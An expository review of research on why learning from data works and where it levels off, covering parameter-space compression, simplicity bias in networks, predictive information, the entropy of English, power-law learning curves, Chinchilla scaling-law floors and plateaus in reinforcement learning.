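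*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this compression of a system's states from a compression of its parameters, in which large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of many microscopic quantities. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) show how the second kind arises. They modelled particles hopping along a line, with seven parameters giving the chances that a particle stays put or moves up to three sites left or right in one time step. They then used Fisher information to calculate how strongly the observed positions depend on each combination of the parameters.

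After one step, all seven parameters matter equally. After many steps, only three combinations of them have much effect: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread. For example, suppose one particle stays or moves one site left or right, each with probability 1/3. Another stays with probability 28/36, moves one site with probability 3/36 in each direction, and moves three sites with probability 1/36 in each direction. The first stays 33% of the time and the second 78%, so observing a few dozen single steps is enough to tell them apart. But both have no drift and the same spread per step, so after 1,000 steps their positions follow practically the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 26 sites.

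Machta and colleagues found a similar hierarchy in a 13-parameter model of a magnet. When they looked at only some of the magnet's sites, spaced further and further apart, only two combinations of parameters remained important, one for temperature and one for the external magnetic field. Models of radioactive decay, signalling inside cells and a neural network also depended mainly on a few combinations, though such fields often lack a clean separation between small and large scales that would explain this.

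This compression makes prediction easier, but it also hides information. As Machta and colleagues note, nobody can work out the bond angle of a water molecule from how particles diffuse in water. A learner that sees only large-scale behaviour can predict it well without discovering the microscopic law.

### Do data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity?

If the world tends to follow simple patterns, a learner that favours them should succeed in many fields without being redesigned for each. Goldblum and colleagues tested both parts of this idea.

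Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors to test whether the labels in datasets are compressible. Suppose a network predicts 50,000 yes-or-no labels with an average log loss of 0.3 bits per label. Given the inputs and the network, a code can then store the labels in about 15,000 bits instead of 50,000. If describing the network takes less than the 35,000 bits saved, the labels are compressible. The researchers did this calculation for tables of data from several fields and for two standard collections of labelled images. In most cases the total compressed size, including the network and the decoding software, was well below the size of the raw labels, which would practically never happen if the labels were random.

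The team first tested convolutional networks, which are designed for images and look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts. They arranged the columns as pixels, although neighbouring columns had no special relation. The networks still predicted well on new rows. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this performance, which suggests that they predicted well mainly because of a general preference for simple rules.

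Next they gave versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from 0. The probability that the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, much as in Solomonoff's scheme. Larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly than smaller ones did.

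GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from human writing, so the team also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, before any training, when its connections were still random. Among the sequences of ten binary symbols it produced, those that repeated a short pattern, such as 0101010101, appeared exponentially more often than irregular ones. Training strengthened this tendency.

The experiments make it plausible that data and networks share some kind of simplicity, but there are different kinds, and repeating a short pattern is a narrow one. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, do a limited amount of computation per input and fail at some problems that a short recursive program solves. Transformers are therefore biased toward simple patterns, but not necessarily those with the shortest programs, and they may fail to learn regularities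 that need long computations.

### Learning with a chosen model

If all labelings of the oatmeal are equally likely, it is as if a separate fair coin flip decided the taste of each kind of bowl, so you learn nothing about the other three kinds by tasting five. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like earlier critics, therefore object that the theorem's average assumes a world in which learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has given no good reason to assume such a world.

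Wolpert replies that he does not recommend the assumption. He uses the theorems to show that a learner's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Knowing that the world is not random doesn't tell anyone which learner to use. He also criticises earlier attempts to refute the theorems with Kolmogorov complexity for assuming that simple problems are more likely and then finding that some learners do better. Goldblum and colleagues at least offer measurements in support of that assumption.

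Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that involves no average. For every rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is a situation in which it fails and another rule succeeds. Putnam's argument about computable predictors is one instance. But they deny that this undermines standard learning algorithms, most of which use both data and a model, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies for the particular problem.

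Suppose the learner assumes that the oatmeal's taste depends on at most one feature. Only eight of the 256 possible labelings fit this assumption: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each of the three features. Any two of these disagree about at least four kinds of bowl, so at most one can fit the results of tasting five different kinds. If the assumption is right, the learner can now predict the other three kinds perfectly. If it is wrong, the tastings will often reveal the mistake, since only 8 of the 32 possible results for five bowls fit any of the eight labelings.

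The algorithm is thus justified relative to the model, in that it does well if the model contains a good hypothesis, but the model itself has no such guarantee. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise finds no absolute justification for any model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that users need a general belief that the world is conducive to learning, because each application rests on local assumptions. They concede that those assumptions also need support, which leads back to the problem of induction.

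Choosing between models can take little data, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could use 20,000 held-back examples to pick the best of 100 million candidates, and with 99% probability its accuracy on new examples from the same source would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. Wolpert objects that such guarantees usually count inputs the learner has already seen. A learner that memorises five kinds of oatmeal and guesses the other three gets about 81% of all eight kinds right, even though it has learned nothing about the three it hasn't seen.

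Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why a sensible algorithm beats a perverse one once somebody has a good model. They do not explain why good models are so often available, and an explanation of that still seems to require the physical structure of the world.

### How far structure takes a learner

A source can have enough structure for learning to start and still leave very little to learn. For example, it might produce bits in pairs, where the first is a fair coin flip and the second copies it. This rule is short, local and constant over time. A learner would spot it within a few dozen symbols, and its average loss would fall from 1 bit per symbol to 0.5 and stay there. Lin and colleagues similarly observe that a random image usually contains much more information than the process that made it. One short sentence can specify a process that produces a billion random bits, but knowing the process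 doesn't help predict the bits.

What remains to be learned may take a great deal of data to measure and be of little use. In the models that Machta and colleagues examined, the importance of successive parameter combinations falls off roughly geometrically. The least important ones they plot would take about 10^10 times as much data to measure as the most important one, and affect the system's behaviour about 100,000 times less. A larger computer would not change this ratio, but a different kind of observation could. For example, the bond angle of water molecules, which diffusion hides, is easy to obtain from the light they absorb.

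## Does a learner ever run out of things to learn?

The source of copied bits has a single rule, so a learner soon has nothing left to discover. Other sources take longer to learn, and some may never be fully learned. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) measures this difference with predictive information, the number of bits that a process's past carries about its future.

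### How predictive information grows

Suppose a learner predicts N symbols in a row, starting with no observations. It knows which kinds of process are possible and how likely each is, but not which one it faces. If it makes the best use of the data, its expected total log loss is

S(N) = hN + I(N)

Here h is the entropy rate, so hN is the total loss over N symbols even for a predictor with an endless record of the past. I(N) is the total excess loss from having to learn along the way, and it equals the predictive information in N symbols. The excess loss on the next symbol is therefore I(N + 1) − I(N). Once predictive information stops growing, this difference is zero and the learner has nothing left to learn.

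Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. S(N) rose in almost a straight line for all three, but subtracting hN revealed large differences. In the first chain, each magnet affected only its neighbours, with a fixed strength, and predictive information stayed constant. In the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 magnets. This gave the learner a number to estimate, so predictive information grew as the logarithm of N. In the third, distant magnets also affected each other, which gave the learner many strengths to estimate, and predictive information grew as a power of N.

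The simple climate of wet and dry days has constant predictive information. A forecaster who knows the rule gains 0.53 bits from yesterday's weather and nothing more from older records. Likewise, someone who knows that a signal repeats a particular cycle of seven different symbols needs only log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits to find the current place in the cycle, and has zero excess loss after that.

If the learner knows the form of a law but has to estimate its K parameters from N observations, predictive information grows as (K/2) log₂ N bits. Four times as much data halves the typical error in each estimate, which adds one binary digit of precision per parameter. The excess loss on the next symbol is about K/(2N) nats. With 10 parameters and 1,000 observations, that is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The coin learner's 0.72/n bits is the same formula with one parameter.

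Power-law growth occurs when more data let the learner ask new questions as well as answer old ones more precisely. For example, a learner might have to find the shape of a smooth probability curve without knowing its formula. With few observations it can draw only a rough histogram, but with more it can use narrower bars. The useful number of bars grows as the square root of N, and so does the predictive information. The table compares a law with 10 parameters to a source whose predictive information is exactly √N bits:

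| Observations | 10 parameters: total learned | 10 parameters: excess loss per symbol | √N source: total learned | √N source: excess loss per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 bits | 0.007 bits | 32 bits | 0.016 bits |
| 1 million | 100 bits | 0.000007 bits | 1,000 bits | 0.0005 bits |
| 1 billion | 150 bits | 0.000000007 bits | 31,600 bits | 0.000016 bits |

A learner never runs out of things to learn from the √N source, yet the learner's excess loss still tends to zero. Until about 3,500 observations, there is less to learn in total from this source than from the 10-parameter law. If the law has more parameters, the √N source overtakes it much later. Bialek and colleagues estimate that a patch of human brain tissue devoted to recognising objects has about 5 billion connections, while a person's eyes take in at most a billion views in the ten years it takes to master the skill.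 Because such a learner always has fewer observations than parameters, the researchers think it may be better to treat it as having infinitely many parameters.

In all three cases, predictive information grows more slowly than the data, which Bialek and colleagues call a law of diminishing returns. If each observation of the √N source carries about one bit, 3.2% of the information helps with prediction after a thousand observations, and 0.1% after a million.

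A source also cannot become richer without limit and stay learnable. If predictive information grows as N^ν, ν must be below 1. As ν approaches 1, new detail arrives almost as fast as the data, so the learner sees too little of each detail to use it, and at ν = 1 the learner cannot distinguish the detail from chance.

### Which kind of source is English?

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time. They saw the preceding letters and guessed until they were right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. A second reader who guessed in the same order could recover the text from those numbers alone, so the numbers contain all the information in the text. Most of the numbers are ones, which makes them easy to compress. With 100 letters of context, Shannon put the entropy between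 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4.75 bits if all letters and the space were equally likely.

The number of guesses shows how a reader ranks the letters but not how confident the reader is. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet instead. A reader divided some capital among the 26 letters and the space, and received 27 times the stake on the correct symbol. How fast the capital grew depended on the probabilities the reader assigned to the symbols. Cover and King also arrived at about 1.3 bits per letter, which corresponds to capital growing elevenfold with every letter.

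Shannon thought the entropy had nearly levelled off by 100 letters, but Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, disagreed in 1990. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) reports that Hilberg saw about a dozen data points on a roughly straight line and conjectured that the total entropy of n letters grows as √n. The loss on the next letter would then be inversely proportional to the square root of the context length. A loss of 1.3 bits after 100 letters would fall to 0.13 bits after 10,000. With enough context the loss would approach zero, so English would have no irreducible error.

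A weaker version of the conjecture still implies that there is always more to learn, but it allows text to be partly random. *L²M* (2025) explains that this version requires only that the information shared by the two halves of a text grow as a power of the text's length. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to every letter raises the entropy of the whole text and the combined entropy of its halves equally, so the information they share doesn't change. Whether a source always has more to learn is therefore a separate question from whether there is a floor on prediction error.

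Hilberg's square root is based on texts of up to 100 letters. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports that compressing far larger collections of text gives an exponent of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, with little difference between languages. With the higher exponent, the excess loss falls more slowly, and halving it takes 32 times as much text instead of four times as much.

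Compression can also give a false impression of endless structure. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that estimates made with the popular Lempel-Ziv method grow roughly as a power law even for sources with a fixed number of parameters. With another compression method, the estimates grow as a power law for natural language but only logarithmically for those simpler sources. This is some of the better evidence that language belongs in the power-law class.

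These compressors start without any knowledge of English, so they have to learn the language as well as the content of a text. A trained language model has already learned the language, so researchers can use it to measure how much the earlier part of a document helps predict what follows. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way, measuring their log loss on the next token. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, and averages four to five characters.

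On web pages, the loss per character was within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters, and it was still falling, with no sign of levelling off, at about 10,000, the longest context tested. The decline was much slower than results from short contexts would suggest. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. Wikipedia articles also became more predictable with context, while the predictability of poetry seemed to plateau. About half of the improvement came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. When the team trained one of the models themselves, it soon learned to use short contexts but took much longer to learn to use long ones.

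Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Scheibner and colleagues tested the models on different collections of text from those they were trained on, so one can't expect the loss to converge to the entropy of the training text. The loss is still an upper limit on the entropy of the test text, but it might fall only because the model is adapting to an unfamiliar style, even where a perfect predictor would gain nothing more. Scheibner and colleagues are unsure whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

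They also looked for long-range structure without using a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. They found weak statistical links even between characters thousands of places apart. This supports the idea that long contexts contain useful information, but links over long distances can arise from chains of shorter ones.

A document might also have a few overall features, such as topic and style, that a reader infers more precisely as they read on. If the number of such features were fixed, English would be in the logarithmic class. Scheibner and colleagues reply that once the reader knew those features, the remaining entropy would have to be below half a bit per character, which is low but not impossible. Power-law growth seems to describe English best over the lengths tested so far, but those reach only 10,000 characters, or a few pages, and the growth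 could stop at greater lengths.

### A long tail of rare patterns

Dębowski's Santa Fe process is a toy model of a text from which a learner can always learn more. The text describes an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each decided once by a fair coin flip. Every statement gives the number of a fact and its answer. The answer gives the learner 1 bit of information the first time a fact comes up and nothing after that. If fact number k comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k², a million statements cover about 1,400 different facts, and a hundred million cover about 14,000. The learner can keep discovering facts forever, but it can never be sure which fact will come up next, so its loss has a floor above zero.

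Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, independently used almost the same model to explain why the errors of neural networks tend to fall as a power of the amount of data. His learner simply memorises. It answers correctly if it has seen a pattern before and makes an error if the pattern is new. If pattern k has frequency f_k, the chance of an error after n examples is

E(n) = Σ f_k (1 − f_k)^n

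because the pattern must be absent from all n examples and then come up in the next one. Suppose the frequencies fall as k^−(1+a), with a greater than zero. Patterns much more common than one in n have almost certainly appeared already, while most of the much rarer ones have not. The boundary is where k^−(1+a) equals 1/n, at k = n^(1/(1+a)). All the patterns beyond k have a combined frequency proportional to k^−a. Putting the boundary value into this gives

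E(n) ∝ n^−(a/(1+a))

For a = 1, the error falls as 1/√n, so 100 times as much data cuts the error by 90%. For a = 0.1, the same increase cuts it by only about a third.

The error of a model with a fixed number of parameters generally falls as 1/n or 1/√n once the amount of data, n, is large enough. The error of large neural networks falls more slowly, with measured exponents below one half, and Hutter conjectures that only data of unbounded complexity can explain this. But unbounded complexity does not always make the error fall this slowly. If there are infinitely many patterns, each half as common as the one before, a learner finds about one new pattern every time the data double, and its error falls roughly as 1/n, like that of a model with a few parameters.

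Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills as well as facts. They assume that a language model learns separate units, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently used. If each quantum takes the same number of examples to learn, the excess loss falls with the amount of data at Hutter's rate. Hutter's model doesn't include model size, but here, if each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss also falls as N^−a, where N is now the size of the language model.

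To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, but at different points, so the average loss followed a smooth power law. The evidence from real text is weaker. They found that predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, so most tokens would have to depend on several quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. In an alternative model from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

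### Deriving learning curves from text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the rate of learning from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer, which they describe as n^−γ for a context of n tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls as they get farther apart, which they describe as n^−β for a distance of n tokens.

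With P training tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about 1/√P. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than that, so it can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the first formula gives an excess loss that falls as

P^−(γ/(2β))

For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ as 0.265 and β as 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Quadrupling the training data would roughly double the usable context and reduce the excess loss by 18%. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by AI, the predicted exponent is 0.185. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of the transformers the team trained.

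The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach, which the researchers do not expect of shallow networks. They could test the theory only up to a few tens of tokens, whereas today's leading models can take in more than 100,000. They also leave open whether other kinds of network could learn faster from the same data. If so, the exponent would depend on both the text and the type of learner, and would not be a limit for every learner.

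Dębowski takes another route from the statistics of language to learning curves. He derives the growth of vocabulary from word frequencies, then goes on to Hilberg's conjecture and a limit on the rate of learning. With the exponent of 0.8 from compression, excess loss can fall no faster than the amount of data to the power −0.2. His theory doesn't predict the actual rate, but the quanta model does, and with the same exponent it gives exactly −0.2. Researchers at OpenAI measured about −0.095 in 2020, a slower rate that conflicts with the quanta model's prediction but is consistent with Dębowski's limit. Dębowski notes that the measured exponents vary widely between studies.

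A power-law curve may arise even when the data contain no power laws. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. A walker at any point moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, so a finite list of links contains everything there is to learn. Neither the network nor the walks contain power laws, yet the excess loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75 over the range tested.

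The team then trained transformers on real text and on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the simplest of which used only the frequencies with which one token follows another. The exponent relating loss to the amount of data stayed near 0.5 throughout, even though the simplest text came from a finite table of probabilities. A power-law learning curve is therefore poor evidence that the data contain endless structure. Direct measurements of the data, such as the growth of predictive information, are better evidence.

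The values near 0.5 are also much higher than those Cagnetta and colleagues found. This may be partly because Barkeshli and colleagues allowed for a floor in their fits, while Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the loss without one. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is.

### Endless structure, shrinking gains

In Hutter's model, there is always another pattern to learn, but each may be so rare that learning it barely reduces the average error. When a = 0.1, to halve the error a learner must know about 1,000 times as many patterns, which takes about 2,000 times as much data. Halving the error three times takes almost nine billion times as much data.

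Average loss weights each pattern by how often it occurs, which may be a poor guide to its value. A disease that affects one patient in a million has almost no effect on a diagnostic system's average loss, but recognising it could save that patient's life. In applications like this, learning can remain worthwhile long after the average loss has stopped improving noticeably.

The amount of data needed to learn rare patterns also depends on how the learner gets it. A random sample of a million patients contains about one case of the disease, while a specialist clinic may have records of hundreds. Hutter's formula assumes random sampling, so it does not apply to a learner that can seek out the clinic's records. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues, which showed in theory and in experiments that carefully selecting training data can make errors fall faster than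 a power law.

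## Do the scaling laws of language models show a lower limit on error?

The formula that developers most often use to describe how language models improve includes an explicit lower limit on loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) to the losses of more than 400 transformers, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The limit applies only to this prediction error and does not mark the point where bigger models stop getting better.

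### The formula term by term

The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the log loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the entropy of natural text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters, which is too small to match the ideal predictor.
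- B/D^β is the further loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps.

The last two terms make up the excess loss, and each shrinks as a power law. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The team also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, and for models with ten and a hundred times as many parameters and tokens, the formula gives:

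| Nats per token | Chinchilla | 10 times both | 100 times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each column needs 100 times as much computing as the one before. Each step halves the excess loss, from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06 nats. If these constants are right, no increase in model size or data could cut Chinchilla's loss by more than 13%.

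### How well researchers know the floor

The constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart. When they fitted the same formula to these results, the floor rose to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original team confirmed that the main cause was their software, which had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them. This made the search for the best constants stop too early. The published value of β was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

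The correction matters most when the law is extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it. For Chinchilla, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, close to the old 1.94. But for a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and training data, the old constants give a loss of 1.75, and under the new ones no model could get that low.

Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the fit in 2026 and also got 1.82. They used the same recovered data, so their result confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence about text. They also found that the formula fits worse than other methods. A small neural network trained to predict the losses had about half the formula's squared error on results excluded from its training. When they fitted a separate curve to each model size, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, although the formula assumes a single value.

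Fitting a different formula can reduce the estimated floor almost to zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the losses of models trained on computer code. Chinchilla's gave a substantial floor, and a rival called Farseer gave one near zero. The paper defends the lower value by arguing that, with enough context, every passage in a finite collection is unique, so only one token follows it and the entropy is zero. That is true of a predictor that has memorised the collection, but in a new program a unique beginning can still have many plausible continuations.

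*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the Chinchilla formula's original guidance to increase model size and data in about equal proportion as computing grows. The formula's long-range forecasts are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts poorly when the largest test run uses 50 times as much computing as the largest run in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative formula whose long-range error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's in one test but nearly the same in another. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found that even equally good fits of the same formula to the same data can give estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differ by a factor of 14 to 146.

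*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes (a byte is about one character of English). The best model in the comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, about 8% higher. If the extrapolation is right, models have little room left to improve on that test.

### What the floor applies to

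A fitted E describes one collection of text, one maximum context length and one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the tokens were twice as long, the floor per token would be about twice as high, although the text would be no harder to predict. Measuring loss per character avoids this problem. At four to five characters per token, 1.82 nats per token is roughly 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range for English.

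The floor also depends on the choice of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to losses on C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants imply a floor of 1.87 nats. Losses can differ greatly between kinds of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.03 on chat logs, so a collection with more code would probably have a lower floor. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true probability law generates it.

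In the derivation by Hoffmann et al., the ideal predictor sees only a limited number of preceding tokens. Cagnetta et al. and Scheibner et al. found that text becomes more predictable with longer contexts, so a model that uses more of the preceding text may have a lower limit on error. Barkeshli et al. got an E of 2.80 for two-layer networks with a context of 100 tokens. Some of that error probably comes from the networks rather than the text. The team made the networks wider but never deeper, so error from any pattern that two layers cannot compute would also count towards E.

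*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the lower limit on loss into a part that more context could remove and a subjective part that would remain. Suppose a model drafts letters for a company. The model can't guess a customer's name, but the company can supply it. It may be impossible to predict from any available information which of two equally good greetings the manager would have chosen. More parameters and training data reduce neither part. If a job requires a loss below the subjective part, the paper recommends redefining the job.

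### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

An important inference in a text, like the diagnosis of a rare disease, may barely affect the average loss. Suppose a detective novel has 100,000 tokens, and one of them reveals which of ten suspects is guilty. A model that assigns the ten suspects equal probability has a loss of 2.3 nats on that token, while a model that correctly infers the culprit has a loss near zero. Averaged over the book, the difference is 0.000023 nats per token, more than 5,000 times smaller than the improvement from 1.94 to 1.81. A model could therefore learn much of this kind of reasoning without a visible change in its average loss.

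Models with similar losses can differ greatly in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about the same amount of computing, but was trained on much less data. On a collection of web pages, Chinchilla's loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's (0.667 bits per byte compared with 0.691). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in college mathematics, where it scored 32% compared with Gopher's 37%. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the text used to measure loss, which would make the comparison of losses less reliable.

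The entropy of human writing also isn't a measure of human intelligence. To predict the results in a physics paper from its description of the experiment, a model might need more knowledge than the physicists had when they started. A model that reached the lower limit on error for such papers could be better at physics than the people who wrote them. Developers also usually train a model further for other goals after it has learned to predict text, and the entropy of text doesn't apply to those goals.

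### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Much of this further training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how performance grows during RL. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems with checkable answers. At regular intervals the model tried 1,000 unseen problems 16 times each. The researchers fitted its pass rate, R, with the curve

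R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the computing used so far, and C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its total gain. If b is 2, about the value for their best recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, more computing is almost useless.

However, a different training recipe can raise the ceiling. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of one recipe differed by only about 0.02. The limit of 0.52 therefore came from a numerical flaw and not from the math problems themselves. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens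 instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much RL computing.

Many changes to training affect only how fast a model learns. When Khatri and colleagues removed components from their final recipe one at a time, most versions approached a similar ceiling, and even the precision fix made little difference to the smaller model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision among the factors that mainly affect speed. It lists the training data, the quality of the automatic checker, the context and the network's design among those that can raise the ceiling.

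The ceiling also depends on what the model learned from text before RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated ceilings for ten RL runs with models of 20 million parameters. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and the loss before RL accounted for 90% of the variation. So lowering the loss seems to make later RL more productive, at least in models this small, even though loss is a poor measure of any particular skill.

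The fitted ceilings need some caution, because the curve assumes that a ceiling exists. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises steadily with the logarithm of computing, fits about as well. In maths, both formulas gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the computing used to fit them. Khatri and colleagues tested a similar range in their largest run, accurately forecasting results from 50,000 to 100,000 processor hours.

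### The record of the frontier

The best available models have kept improving, even though individual recipes level off. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The highest score on it rose by about 14 to 15 points a year from 2024 to September 2026, with no visible plateau. Developers changed their data, algorithms and training methods during this time, so these scores come from a succession of recipes.

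The resources behind this progress grew much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, hardware improvements provide 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase what they call effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. By these estimates, each gain of 14 or 15 points on the index took about ten times as much effective compute as the one before.

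This ratio is the basis of the sceptics' best argument, which Ord has also made in earlier essays. In the Chinchilla formula, when developers split computing optimally between parameters and data, the excess loss falls as computing to the power −0.15 with the original constants and −0.18 with Barkeshli and colleagues' refit. Halving the excess loss takes 50 to 90 times as much computing. Halving it three times takes between 100,000 and 800,000 times as much, which no budget could cover at today's prices. Developers would also need far more training text, which may run out first.

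One reply is that the cost of computing is also falling exponentially. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall by a factor of at least four each year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This forecast depends on algorithms continuing to improve as they have, and those improvements may also have diminishing returns.

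Another reply is that steady gains on an index are not necessarily small, because an index point, like an Elo point, has no natural size. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will make ability grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) draws an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, and concludes that accuracy will level off near 95%. His calculation is weak. The curve is based on only two models, and he uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although in the Chinchilla formula it is the exponent for parameters. His estimates of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute are also inconsistent. In one place he gives 1 to 2 percentage points, and in another he gives 12, falling to 3 and then to less than 1.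 Any exam score must level off by 100% anyway. By his own figures, 5.6 times as much compute would raise accuracy from 90% to 95%, halving the number of errors.

### Tasks that give poor feedback

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, offers a more interesting argument for scepticism. He claims that the ceiling on progress depends on the information a task gives the learner, and that neither larger models nor better algorithms can make up for missing information. He ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback:

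| Feedback | Example | Effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None: rival hypotheses predict the same observations | A measure that people have learned to game completely | No progress |
| Adversarial: the target changes in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
| Noisy: each observation is only partly reliable | Spam detection | Depends on the data |
| Indirect: errors eventually show up, but nothing proves an answer right | Testing a program | Progress without confirmation |
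| Direct: a check settles every answer at once | Checking a formal proof | Predictable |

Code provides unusually good feedback. A compiler, the software that translates a program for the machine, rejects invalid programs and can often identify the faulty line. Programs also consist of parts that keep their meaning when reused elsewhere. A model that learns by predicting existing code gets a correction at every token, while one that learns only whether its finished program passed a test gets a single bit of information. Zhao uses this difference to explain why learning from examples of code has scaled more reliably than reinforcement learning.

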